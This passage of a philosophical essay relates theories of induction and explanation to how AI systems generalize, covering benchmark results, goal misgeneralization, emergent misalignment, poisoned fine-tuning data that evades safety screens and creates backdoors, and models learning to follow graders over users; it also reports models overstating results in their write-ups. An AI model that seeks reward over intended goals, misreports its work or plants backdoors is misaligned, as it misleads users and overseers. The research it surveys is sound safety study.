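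In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2015) calls an explanation bad to the extent that it fails to account for what it should explain, conflicts with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. He answers the problem of underdetermination by saying that scientists reject most theories that fit the evidence for these faults, without doing any experiment. The coefficient 0.0002 in the assistant's curved temperature rule resembles the magic seed, because nothing about bodies or heat requires that number.

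### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory of gravity predicted, even allowing for the pull of the other known planets. Extrapolating these errors could at best have improved predictions of Uranus's own position. Urbain Le Verrier and, independently, John Couch Adams conjectured that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and used the errors to calculate where that planet had to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest searched the sky from Berlin and found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

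Le Verrier's explanation was partly wrong. He placed Neptune about 36 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, when it is about 30 times as far, and estimated its mass at about twice the true value. These errors largely offset each other over the relevant years, so he still predicted its direction well.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers later put the excess at 43 seconds of arc per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. He again conjectured unseen matter, this time a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported that he had seen such a planet cross the face of the sun. Le Verrier believed him, and the planet was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but nobody confirmed a sighting. In November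 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, accounts for the 43 seconds without an extra planet.

Le Verrier used the same reasoning both times. He kept Newton's law and added an unseen body, so only observation could show which conjecture would succeed. This fits Popper's view that a theory should be judged by how it fares in tests, not by how someone arrived at it.

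The Mercury case also shows that refuting a theory is harder than finding a black swan. A failed prediction implies that some assumption is false, but the fault may lie in the law, the list of planets or the instruments. Neutrinos once seemed to travel faster than light because an optical cable was poorly attached. Deutsch accepts that failed predictions are ambiguous in this way. In his account, they make a theory problematic, and scientists should count it as refuted only when they have a good rival that explains at least as much. Newton's theory was problematic in this sense for 56 years. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, adds that Einstein was slow to give up his own theories. A 1913 version of his theory of gravity yielded only 18 of the 43 seconds, and he kept working with it for two more years.

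Before 1915, astronomers had other ways to fit Mercury's orbit. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that an exponent of about 2.00000016 instead of 2 would give the observed motion. The only evidence for that number was Mercury's orbit, and Hall could have chosen a larger exponent if the anomaly had been larger. General relativity has no such number to adjust, so an anomaly of 60 seconds of arc per century would have been evidence against it.

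### Predicting harm at 40 °C

A resting adult produces roughly 100 watts of heat and has to lose it at the same rate to keep a core temperature near 37 °C. Some of this heat passes from the skin to the surroundings at a rate roughly proportional to the temperature difference between them, and evaporating sweat removes more. Suppose for simplicity that the skin stays at 34 °C.

| Air temperature | Skin minus air | Direct flow of heat |
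|---|---|---|
| 16 °C | 18 °C | Out of the body, fast |
| 22 °C | 12 °C | Out of the body, more slowly |
| 34 °C | 0 °C | None |
| 40 °C | −6 °C | Into the body, at half the 22 °C rate |

At 40 °C, sweating has to remove both the heat the body makes and the heat it absorbs from the air. If the air is too humid for sweat to evaporate, or the person cannot sweat enough, their core temperature rises and they are in danger.

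This argument predicts harm at 40 °C without any observation of a person at that temperature. It relies on other evidence, such as experiments on cooling objects and measurements of the heat that bodies produce. It also fits the assistant's four records, if a person sitting still at 16 °C loses heat too fast and is better off in a warmer room. It explains why comfort must stop rising with temperature, which neither the records nor the claim that temperature affects comfort could explain alone.

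The explanation also extends to other cases. It implies that humid heat is worse than dry heat at the same temperature. It applies to the person's dog, which hardly sweats and cools itself mainly by panting. Combined with the fact that a fever raises the temperature the body tries to maintain, it explains why someone with a rising fever can shiver at 22 °C. However, it does not give a comfort score for any of these cases, and concluding that a dangerous core temperature is bad for the person requires a further assumption.

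An inductivist will reply that physicists learned how objects cool by observing them, so the prediction is still an extrapolation from cups of tea to people. Deutsch disagrees, arguing that the law physicists conjectured was about all warm objects from the start, so nobody had to extend it to people. The prediction still concerns a situation outside the agent's experience, and it could be false. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the law's success with other objects is a reason to believe it in this situation.

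### Inference to the best explanation

Many philosophers think that explanatory success is a reason for belief. In 1965 Gilbert Harman gave the name "inference to the best explanation" to inferring that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any available rival. He argued that ordinary induction is a special case of it. If every fish in a catch is longer than ten centimetres, we may infer that all the fish in the lake are, because that would explain the catch. We should not infer this if the net has ten-centimetre holes, because the holes explain the catch better.

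Peter Lipton developed the idea in a 1991 book. He distinguished the likeliest explanation, which the evidence supports most, from the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were true. "Opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power" is very likely but gives almost no understanding. Lipton claimed that loveliness is a guide to likeliness. If it were not, inferring the best explanation would only mean believing whatever is most probable.

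One of Lipton's main examples was Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna in the 1840s. Far more women died of childbed fever in a maternity ward staffed by medical students than in a neighbouring one staffed by midwives. Bad air could not explain the difference, since both wards had the same air. Then a colleague died of a similar illness after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis conjectured that students were carrying matter from corpses to the women. He made them disinfect their hands, and the death rate fell sharply. The hypothesis explained the difference between the wards, the colleague's death and the effect of disinfection, and Lipton took this as good reason to believe it.

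Charles Darwin argued for natural selection in the same way. Norton quotes his remark that "it can hardly be supposed that a false theory would explain" so many large classes of facts so well. Popper and Deutsch reject this inference. Deutsch holds that a result consistent with a theory gives it no support and can help it only by causing problems for its rivals. On Harman and Lipton's view, the discovery of Neptune gave people more reason to believe Newton's theory, whereas on Popper's it showed only that the theory had passed a severe test.

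Norton argues that scientists do treat evidence as support. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, attaches degrees of confidence to its findings and calls human influence on warming "unequivocal". This is good evidence about how scientists reason, though a follower of Popper could answer that scientists are mistaken in thinking that evidence supports their findings.

### Acting on a well-tested theory

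In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) describes a physicist on an airliner who asked a boy which way his helium balloon would move when the plane accelerated. The boy expected it to move backwards, and a flight attendant bet the physicist that it would not move forwards. It moved forwards, because the heavier air presses towards the back of the cabin and pushes the balloon the other way. Explaining the forces on the balloon gave a better prediction than extrapolating from how loose objects usually behave. Salmon uses the story to distinguish predictions that test a theory from predictions that guide action, such as placing a bet. A false prediction can be valuable in a test, but someone who has to act wants a true one.

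To predict anything, a physicist needs a general premise, but infinitely many unrefuted premises lead to conflicting predictions. One is that air behaves as usual until today's flight and differently from then on. Popper advised acting on the best-corroborated theory, but he also said that corroboration only describes how a theory has performed in the past. Salmon argues that if past performance is a reason to expect future success, Popper is relying on induction, and if it isn't, he has no reason to prefer a well-tested theory when he has to act.

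Popper's colleague John Watkins replied that an agent should use the better-corroborated hypothesis "since he has nothing else to go on". Salmon pointed out that the agent could toss a coin or choose the hypothesis with fewer letters. If Watkins meant that the agent has nothing else rational to go on, he assumed what he had to prove. Popper added that no method is more rational than critical discussion. Salmon answered that if no method has any rational justification, one could defend consulting fortune cookies in the same way.

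Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, defends Popper's theory of knowledge but agrees that Popper's advice about action contradicts it. He proposes that rationality permits us to act on the best-tested theory but does not require it. Scientists often act against such theories to refute them, and Frederick says that Galileo built a telescope although the best optical theory of the time ruled it out. The proposal is consistent, but it implies that an assistant would not be irrational to heat a sick person's room to 40 °C on the theory that people thrive in heat. Frederick notes that someone testing Galileo's law of falling bodies need not jump out of a tenth-storey window, but this advice makes sense only if one already expects the law to hold.

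Deutsch's criterion rules out many of the rivals. A theory in which air changes its behaviour today for no reason is a bad explanation, and Deutsch thinks scientists rarely have more than one or two good explanations to choose from. But he also says that a good explanation can be less true than a bad one. The physicist therefore still needs a reason to expect the good explanation's prediction to come true, and Deutsch's account does not provide one. So Salmon's objection succeeds against anyone who denies that explanatory success supports belief. An agent that has to act must assume that good explanations are more likely to be right about the next case, and that assumption is inductive.

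### The best of a bad lot

Defenders of inference to the best explanation accept that assumption, but they must show that it is reasonable. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen objected that we can choose only among explanations that someone has thought of, and the best of these may be the best of a bad lot. Suppose we have two explanations, one ten times as probable as the other, and there is a 30% chance that one of them is true. The better one then has a probability of only about 27%. We could complete the list by adding "none of these", but, as Deutsch observes, the denial of an explanation is not an explanation, so we could not use it to predict what will happen.

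Lipton replied that van Fraassen could not consistently accept that scientists rank explanations reliably while denying that they often find true ones. Scientists use background theories to rank new explanations, and if those theories were mostly false, the rankings would be unreliable. Scientists chose those background theories as the best of earlier candidates, so the earlier candidates must often have included something close to the truth. The reply works against someone who trusts the rankings, but a more thorough sceptic can reject them too.

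In a 2006 book, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists' lists of possible explanations have repeatedly been incomplete, missing alternatives that the evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. His main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's idea that cells throughout the body shed particles that collect in the reproductive organs. Similarly, astronomers trying to explain Mercury's orbit in 1859 could consider a hidden planet, a ring of small bodies or a heavier Venus, but not Einstein's theory.

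One reply is that science now has far more researchers and better instruments, so its lists of candidate theories are more complete. Stanford doubts this because he thinks modern funding and peer review discourage unusual ideas. A better reply here is that a new theory often leaves most of the old theory's predictions almost unchanged. General relativity changed the predicted precession of Mercury's orbit by 43 seconds of arc per century and gave no reason to doubt that Neptune exists. Unconceived alternatives are therefore most dangerous far from the conditions in which people have tested a theory. Engineers have tested the physics of heat well above 40 °C, so any alternative would have to agree with it there. Claims about how a particular person will feel are much less protected in this way.

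### Whether the preference is an inductive bias

Deutsch denies that he is offering a principle of induction, since a theory's reach comes from its content and nobody uses reach to derive the theory. But before anyone has travelled south, the tilt theory and the rule that the rest of the world has Mediterranean seasons fit the data equally well. A learner who prefers explanations that are hard to vary will choose the tilt theory. That preference is an inductive bias, and by the counting result, data alone cannot justify it.

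A comment on the LessWrong post *the worldview of david deutsch* calls the preference for hard-to-vary explanations a form of Occam's razor, because such explanations have no redundant parts. Deutsch disagrees, since "Demeter did it" is very simple but easy to vary. The two ideas are more alike if we measure simplicity relative to everything else an agent knows, as Ebtekar and colleagues do. The tilt theory then adds little complexity because it reuses geometry and the physics of heat, whereas Demeter's power over the weather has no such support. Simplicity can be measured as program length, but Deutsch gives no precise measure of how hard an explanation is to vary.

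Probability theory partly justifies the bias. Suppose an adaptable myth could equally well have accommodated opposite seasons in the south, identical seasons, no seasons or weekly ones, and so gives each a probability of 1/4. The tilt theory gives opposite seasons a probability of 1. When travellers report opposite seasons, the odds shift towards the tilt theory by a factor of four. The shift is this large because the tilt theory ruled out the other three outcomes, which is close to what Popper wanted from a severe test. But this calculation counts a successful prediction as support for a theory, which Popper and Deutsch reject, and it raises a theory's odds only for predictions that people have already checked.

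The bias also applies only to explanations that someone has already proposed, and Deutsch says that scientific method does not prescribe how to create them. Machines can do some of the work of creating them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, then chose and ran experiments to decide between them. Adam started from existing biological knowledge written in logical form, and it used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis, as an inductivist would recommend.

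## How AI systems perform in unfamiliar situations

AI systems provide evidence about all of these accounts, because engineers can train them on far more text, images and practice problems than any person meets in a lifetime and then test them on something new. The leading systems are large language models, neural networks trained first to predict text and then through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this broad training produces general rules that carry over to new cases or only a larger store of old cases, one of which usually resembles the next problem. They also disagree about whether goals carry over to new situations as well as skills do.

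It is hard to test whether a system has learned a general rule, because a system that has memorized enough examples can give the same answers. Suppose one pupil has memorized every sum of two-digit numbers and another has learned how to carry. Both get 47 + 38 right, so a tester would need longer numbers to distinguish them. If the first pupil had also memorized the three-digit sums, a three-digit test wouldn't distinguish them either. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so testers seldom know which examples a model was trained on.

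### Puzzles and games designed to be new

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score on a familiar task may reflect only practice, and that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He designed the ARC-AGI tests to do this. In the first two, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow.

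Models now do very well on these puzzles. According to *Results*, the score list published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. Human scores are harder to state. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives 97% and 98% for the two people who tried the original private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that this result, often cited as a human score of 100%, does not mean any one person solved every puzzle.

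These puzzles share a format, so a model can practise on similar ones. *ARC Prize 2025* reports a sign that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had done so. When given grids written as digits, the model correctly matched the digits to ARC's own colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned colours.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions. Players have to act to find out what each control does, what the goal is and how to reach it. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, they were not selected for skill at puzzles, and people can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a model loses points if it needs more. ARC Prize first used the second-best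 player's number of actions on each level, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this let lucky runs set the standard.

In the spring of 2026, models could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's list.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
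|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Several models in the table solve most of the grid puzzles but almost none of the games. Inkling 2 Small, for example, solves four puzzles in five, but that ability did not carry over to working out the rules of a game. This fits the view that some models have mainly memorized many puzzles of one kind, although games also require exploration and a long memory.

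Part of AI models' apparent inability to learn the rules of new games came from forgetting. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it the state of the game and determines what it retains between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. GPT-6 Astra similarly scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning.

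When its hidden reasoning was preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and the required order of moves, in a compact shorthand it invented during play. In a separate trial where it could run code, Astra faced a maze with guards and patrols. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols' movements, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

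This is good evidence for the account based on world models. It also resembles Popper's trial and error. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that follows that method explicitly. The system tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. Running offline on a single graphics processor, it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 72.56% in the competition's final results.

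Two things limit what these scores show about extrapolation. First, every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the designers assumed only basic knowledge that people share, such as how objects behave. This gives an advantage to learners whose inductive bias resembles ours. By the counting result, no learner could do better than chance if the rules were drawn at random from all possible ones. Second, the games may overlap with training data. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorizing solutions, but it can still practise on thousands of similar games. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 came out less than two months apart, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the jump in scores between them came from such practice. Astra's low number of actions shows that it needed little experience within each game, but that number doesn't include its experience from training.

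### Occasional failures on easy questions

A learner that has acquired a general rule should apply it to every case the rule covers, including easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that people find simple. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so that a model can get one right and another wrong.

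Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and succeeded at least once in every family of questions. But when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, the average for these five fell to 86%. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

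Some of this drop is to be expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than randomly chosen easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Still, a pupil who has learned to carry and can add 47 and 38 can usually add 48 and 37 too. The results suggest that the best models have the relevant abilities but do not always use them.

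Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. This supports the emphasis on relevant features, because a system that misperceives steam can't reliably apply a rule for counting mugs without it, and reasoning further about a misread picture does not correct the error. Overlap with the training data is a minor concern, since Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and any prior exposure would have made the models look more reliable than they are.

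### Stating a rule before answering

If explicit rules help with new cases, a model should do better on them when it writes down a rule first. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by splitting the work between two copies of a model. The first copy is given three solved examples of a task, but not the question to be answered. It writes a rule, a procedure of three to six steps, and a statement of where the rule applies. The second copy uses this text to answer the question.

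Without special training, writing a rule first made the answers worse. On types of task kept out of training, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 53% when it answered directly from the examples and 38% when it wrote a rule first. Much stronger models also lost accuracy, and GPT-5 fell from 74% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on many tasks to train the small model's rule-writing copy, rewarding rules that led the other copy to correct answers. Accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks rose to 63%. The trained small model also wrote more useful rules than an untrained model eight times its size.

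The rules became more general after training. When the researchers removed one of the three examples and asked for the rule again, its meaning changed by 0.325 on their scale before training and by 0.087 after it. Accuracy fell from 63% to 34% in a version that didn't state where a rule applies. Most of the benefit also depended on writing the rule, since the trained model scored 56% when it answered without writing one, only slightly more than before training.

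Experience on many tasks was not enough, since a version that trained on varied tasks without stating rules scored only 29%. These results support Deutsch's and Popper's emphasis on explicit conjectures. But the ability to make good conjectures came from a long record of which earlier ones had worked, and Deutsch and Popper would not like that condition. The evidence for truly new cases is moderate, because the unfamiliar tasks came from BIG-Bench, which has been public for years, and the original model may have seen many of them.

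### Mathematical proofs and research

In 2026 AI solved famous problems whose answers could not have been in any training data. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, as OpenAI mentions in its account of the model's low scores on ARC-AGI-3. The conjecture states that every network that cannot be split by cutting a single link has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science (September 2026), in "Why would you ruin your career?", reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. In November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

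These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that models can only retrieve stored answers, but weaker evidence against the idea that they only recombine stored techniques. Overlap with existing work is also in dispute. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that what he typed into its coding tool could not have influenced the model.

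Results in research without proofs have been more modest. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a way of training AI as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen this method, achieved 15% of its performance gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that knew of the method from their training data did better but still fell short, which makes this a rare case where the effect of overlap between the training data and the test is visible.

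The two kinds of problem differ partly in how easy it is to check an answer. Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in a thousand of being correct, and the attempts are independent. A single attempt picked at random will almost certainly be wrong. But if a computer can check every proof, a system that makes 10,000 attempts will find at least one correct proof with a probability above 99.99%. Checkable answers also help in training, because they provide a reward that does not depend on anyone's opinion.

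A valid proof also leaves no inductive risk in its conclusion. Choosing which approach to try is an inductive judgement, but a wrong choice only wastes time. An agent judging a heatwave or a fever lacks this protection because nothing checks its answer before it acts. Training methods fall in between, since researchers can measure how well one works, but only by running an expensive experiment each time. The mathematical successes therefore support Popper's picture of bold guesses and severe tests, but they provide less evidence about how reliable a model's first guess is in a new situation.

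Results on everyday office work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong gave six models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. But such findings may soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

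### Agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

All of these tests measure what a system can do in a new situation, not what it will try to do. Researchers first studied the second question in simple games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received reward only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

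Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. In one game, an agent earned reward for opening chests and needed keys to open them. Keys were scarce during training. When researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept gathering keys it had no use for.

"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fit every training level equally well, so the agent could not determine from the reward which goal to learn. This is underdetermination applied to goals. The result supports the account based on relevant features, which does not guarantee success when a feature that the learned rule uses changes. It also suggests varying the training levels as a remedy. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small percentage of those levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. Overlap between training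 and test data does not weaken these results, because the agents learned everything they knew inside the games. The drawback of that control is that the games are very simple.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway. The agent could observe that it was repeatedly losing reward, but it had learned to follow a partner rather than to look for the right order.

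### Narrow training with wide effects

CoinRun's agent learned a goal too closely tied to its training levels. Language models can make the opposite mistake and learn something much broader than their training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for computer code and receives code with undisclosed security holes. Afterwards the model gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as recommending that AI rule over people. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

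The researchers repeated the training with the same faulty code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a class about security. This time the model's other answers did not become hostile, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. The first set of examples fits both "write insecure code" and the broader hypothesis "act against the user's interests", but the second set does not fit the broader one.

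It is less clear why a model should learn the broader rule. In the 2025 post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied a model trained on bad medical advice. To confine the bad advice to medicine, they had to add a penalty for changes in the model's other behaviour. The broad version fitted the examples equally well with smaller changes to the model's adjustable numbers. This supports the account based on simplicity if we measure simplicity relative to what the model has already learned, as Ebtekar and colleagues propose. A model that has read many stories about villains needs only a small change to imitate one. This overlap with earlier training also limits what the experiments show about goals, because the model may be reproducing a familiar type of character. A wide change in its answers doesn't show that it has a new aim that it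 would pursue with skill.

The effect is also hard to prevent by inspecting the training data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues ("Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research", October 2026) had Claude write examples that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misbehave. After enough practice against the screen, Claude succeeded, mainly with fiction and role-play. Clarke and colleagues ("Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect", November 2026) found that harmful examples with little effect by themselves can produce a backdoor, bad behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger, when researchers mix in contrasting harmless examples. The model plausibly learns from the contrast which feature separates the two kinds of example. Varied data helps a learner find relevant features, including unwanted ones.

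### Learning to seek reward

In most reinforcement learning for language models, the reward comes from a grader, such as a program that runs tests or another model that scores answers. Designers intend the grader's scores to reflect what users and developers want, and in training they mostly do. If the household assistant learned from comfort ratings, for example, it would take nearly the same actions whether its goal was to make the person comfortable or to get high ratings.

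In "Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs", Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more.

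This is evidence that wide experience can yield a general rule, since a model that had only stored successful answers would have no basis for following a grader's newly described wishes. The researchers supplied those wishes themselves, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on the same conflicts. But the models did not learn the rule their designers intended. The study covers one training run, and models that also receive safety training may behave differently.

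"Toward a Science of RL Dynamics" (van der Weij et al., December 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of how such traits spread. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a model practises 10,000 times in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward 10,000 times, and so can a general strategy. If the model instead practises 100 times in each of 100 environments, each local trick can earn reward only 100 times, while the general strategy can still earn it 10,000 times.

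The trend that Højmark and colleagues observed is consistent with this prediction but is not a test of it, because they compared earlier and later stages of training rather than more and less varied training. A direct test would be to train several models for equally long, each on a different number of environments.

If the prediction is right, varied training reduces errors like the one in CoinRun but strengthens reward-seeking. It helped in CoinRun because running to the end of a level is a losing strategy when the coin is in the middle. No training level can make reward-seeking a losing strategy, because whenever the designers' aims conflict with the grader's scores, training strengthens the behaviour that scores higher. A more accurate grader makes such conflicts rarer, but seeking reward still never scores lower than pursuing the intended goal.

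## Reasoning from one's own experience to another's welfare

An agent meant to help people, and not just earn high ratings from them, needs beliefs about what is good or bad for them. It cannot measure someone's pain directly. A person can at least start from their own experience. Someone who burned a hand last week knows how a burn feels and expects it to feel much the same to others. This extrapolates from the only mind the person knows from the inside to everyone else's.

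### The argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill set out the inference in 1865. In his own case, he found that something happens to his body, he has a feeling, and then he behaves in a certain way. In other people he could observe only the first and last steps, but because these followed each other as regularly as in his own case, he concluded that other people have the feeling in between too. Bertrand Russell gave a general principle in 1948. If every instance of behaviour B that we can check is caused by a feeling A, then A is probably the cause in most of the instances we cannot check.

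Ludwig Wittgenstein asked how he could "generalize the one case so irresponsibly". There are about eight billion people, and each of us has directly experienced only one person's feelings. The conclusion that burns hurt other people also seems impossible to check. The first emerald observed after the changeover will show whether emeralds are "green" or "grue", but no observation will ever distinguish "burns hurt everyone" from "burns hurt me, and other people only behave as if they were hurt", because both hypotheses predict the same winces and screams.

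Defenders of the argument, such as Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson, reply that one case can be enough if it reveals a causal link. When I touch a hot pan, I learn that the burn causes pain and that the pain makes me pull my hand away. Similar causes normally have similar effects, and other people's nerves are built like mine. Background knowledge of this kind also let Marie Curie generalize from one sample of radium chloride. The reply works best for burns, since human bodies respond to heat in similar ways. It supports a much weaker conclusion about who will enjoy a loud party. Inferring a feeling from behaviour is also riskier than inferring it from an injury, because the same behaviour can have different causes, as when an actor groans without being in pain.

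We accept many conclusions that nobody can check directly, such as what a dinosaur ate on a particular day. But an agent that cannot check a belief also cannot correct it, so its beliefs depend more on the bias it starts with. Several of the biases already described favour the ordinary hypothesis, "burns hurt", over "burns hurt if the body is mine", because it uses fewer features and leaves no exception to explain.

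Other philosophers, including Robert Pargetter, drop the analogy and treat other minds as the best explanation of behaviour, much as Neptune was the best explanation of Uranus's path. The evidence then includes everything other people do, so the argument no longer rests on a single case. But the explanation seems to need only some inner state that injury produces and that makes people withdraw. Whether this state feels bad makes no difference to the predictions. To conclude that it feels bad, we have to return to our own case, where a state of that kind hurts, so the two arguments are stronger together.

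### Imagining another person's circumstances and tastes

We can know that others have feelings without knowing how good or bad a situation is for them. Imagining ourselves in their place misleads us when our tastes differ from theirs. Someone who likes cold rooms, for example, would imagine enjoying a room in which another person shivers. The economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that we should imagine being in the other person's circumstances with their constitution, including their body, upbringing and tastes. He defended this by assuming that people's basic psychological reactions are much the same once we have allowed for all such differences. He accepted that observation could not prove this assumption, which is the same inductive bias that supports the argument from analogy.

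Harsanyi used these comparisons in ethics. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming any of the people affected by a decision. This observer would choose the option with the highest average welfare. But an average requires a common scale, and people's choices do not supply one. Suppose Ann and Ben share a room:

| | Room at 18 °C | Room at 24 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's score | 8 | 2 |
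| Ben's score | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Average with Ben's scores doubled | 7 | 8 |

The scores represent each person's choices, including choices between gambles. Doubling all of Ben's scores leaves his choices the same but changes which temperature is better on average. For reasons like this, the economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could establish that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Harsanyi answered that if two people react alike in every way we can observe, it is unwarranted to suppose that one of them feels everything twice as strongly. This is reasonable for people who do react alike, but it helps less in comparing Ann with Ben, and very little in comparing a person with a dog.

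Harsanyi also expected well-informed observers to agree about such comparisons, because the same psychological laws determine how anyone with a given constitution would react. John Broome objected in 1993 that the causes of a preference are different from what it is about. Two observers could know exactly why Ann hates heat and Ben hates cold and still disagree about which of them is worse off.

### Experiences one has never had

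The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that imagination sometimes fails even when people judge their own future welfare. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she describes someone who has the chance to become a vampire. The person's friends have all done it and love it, but they say no human can understand what it is like. Her main real example is having a first child. The value of such an outcome depends partly on what it is like, which nobody can know before having the experience. So a person cannot assign the outcome a value beforehand or choose rationally by comparing expected values. Some of these experiences also change what a person cares about, which raises the question of whether the old or the new preferences should count.

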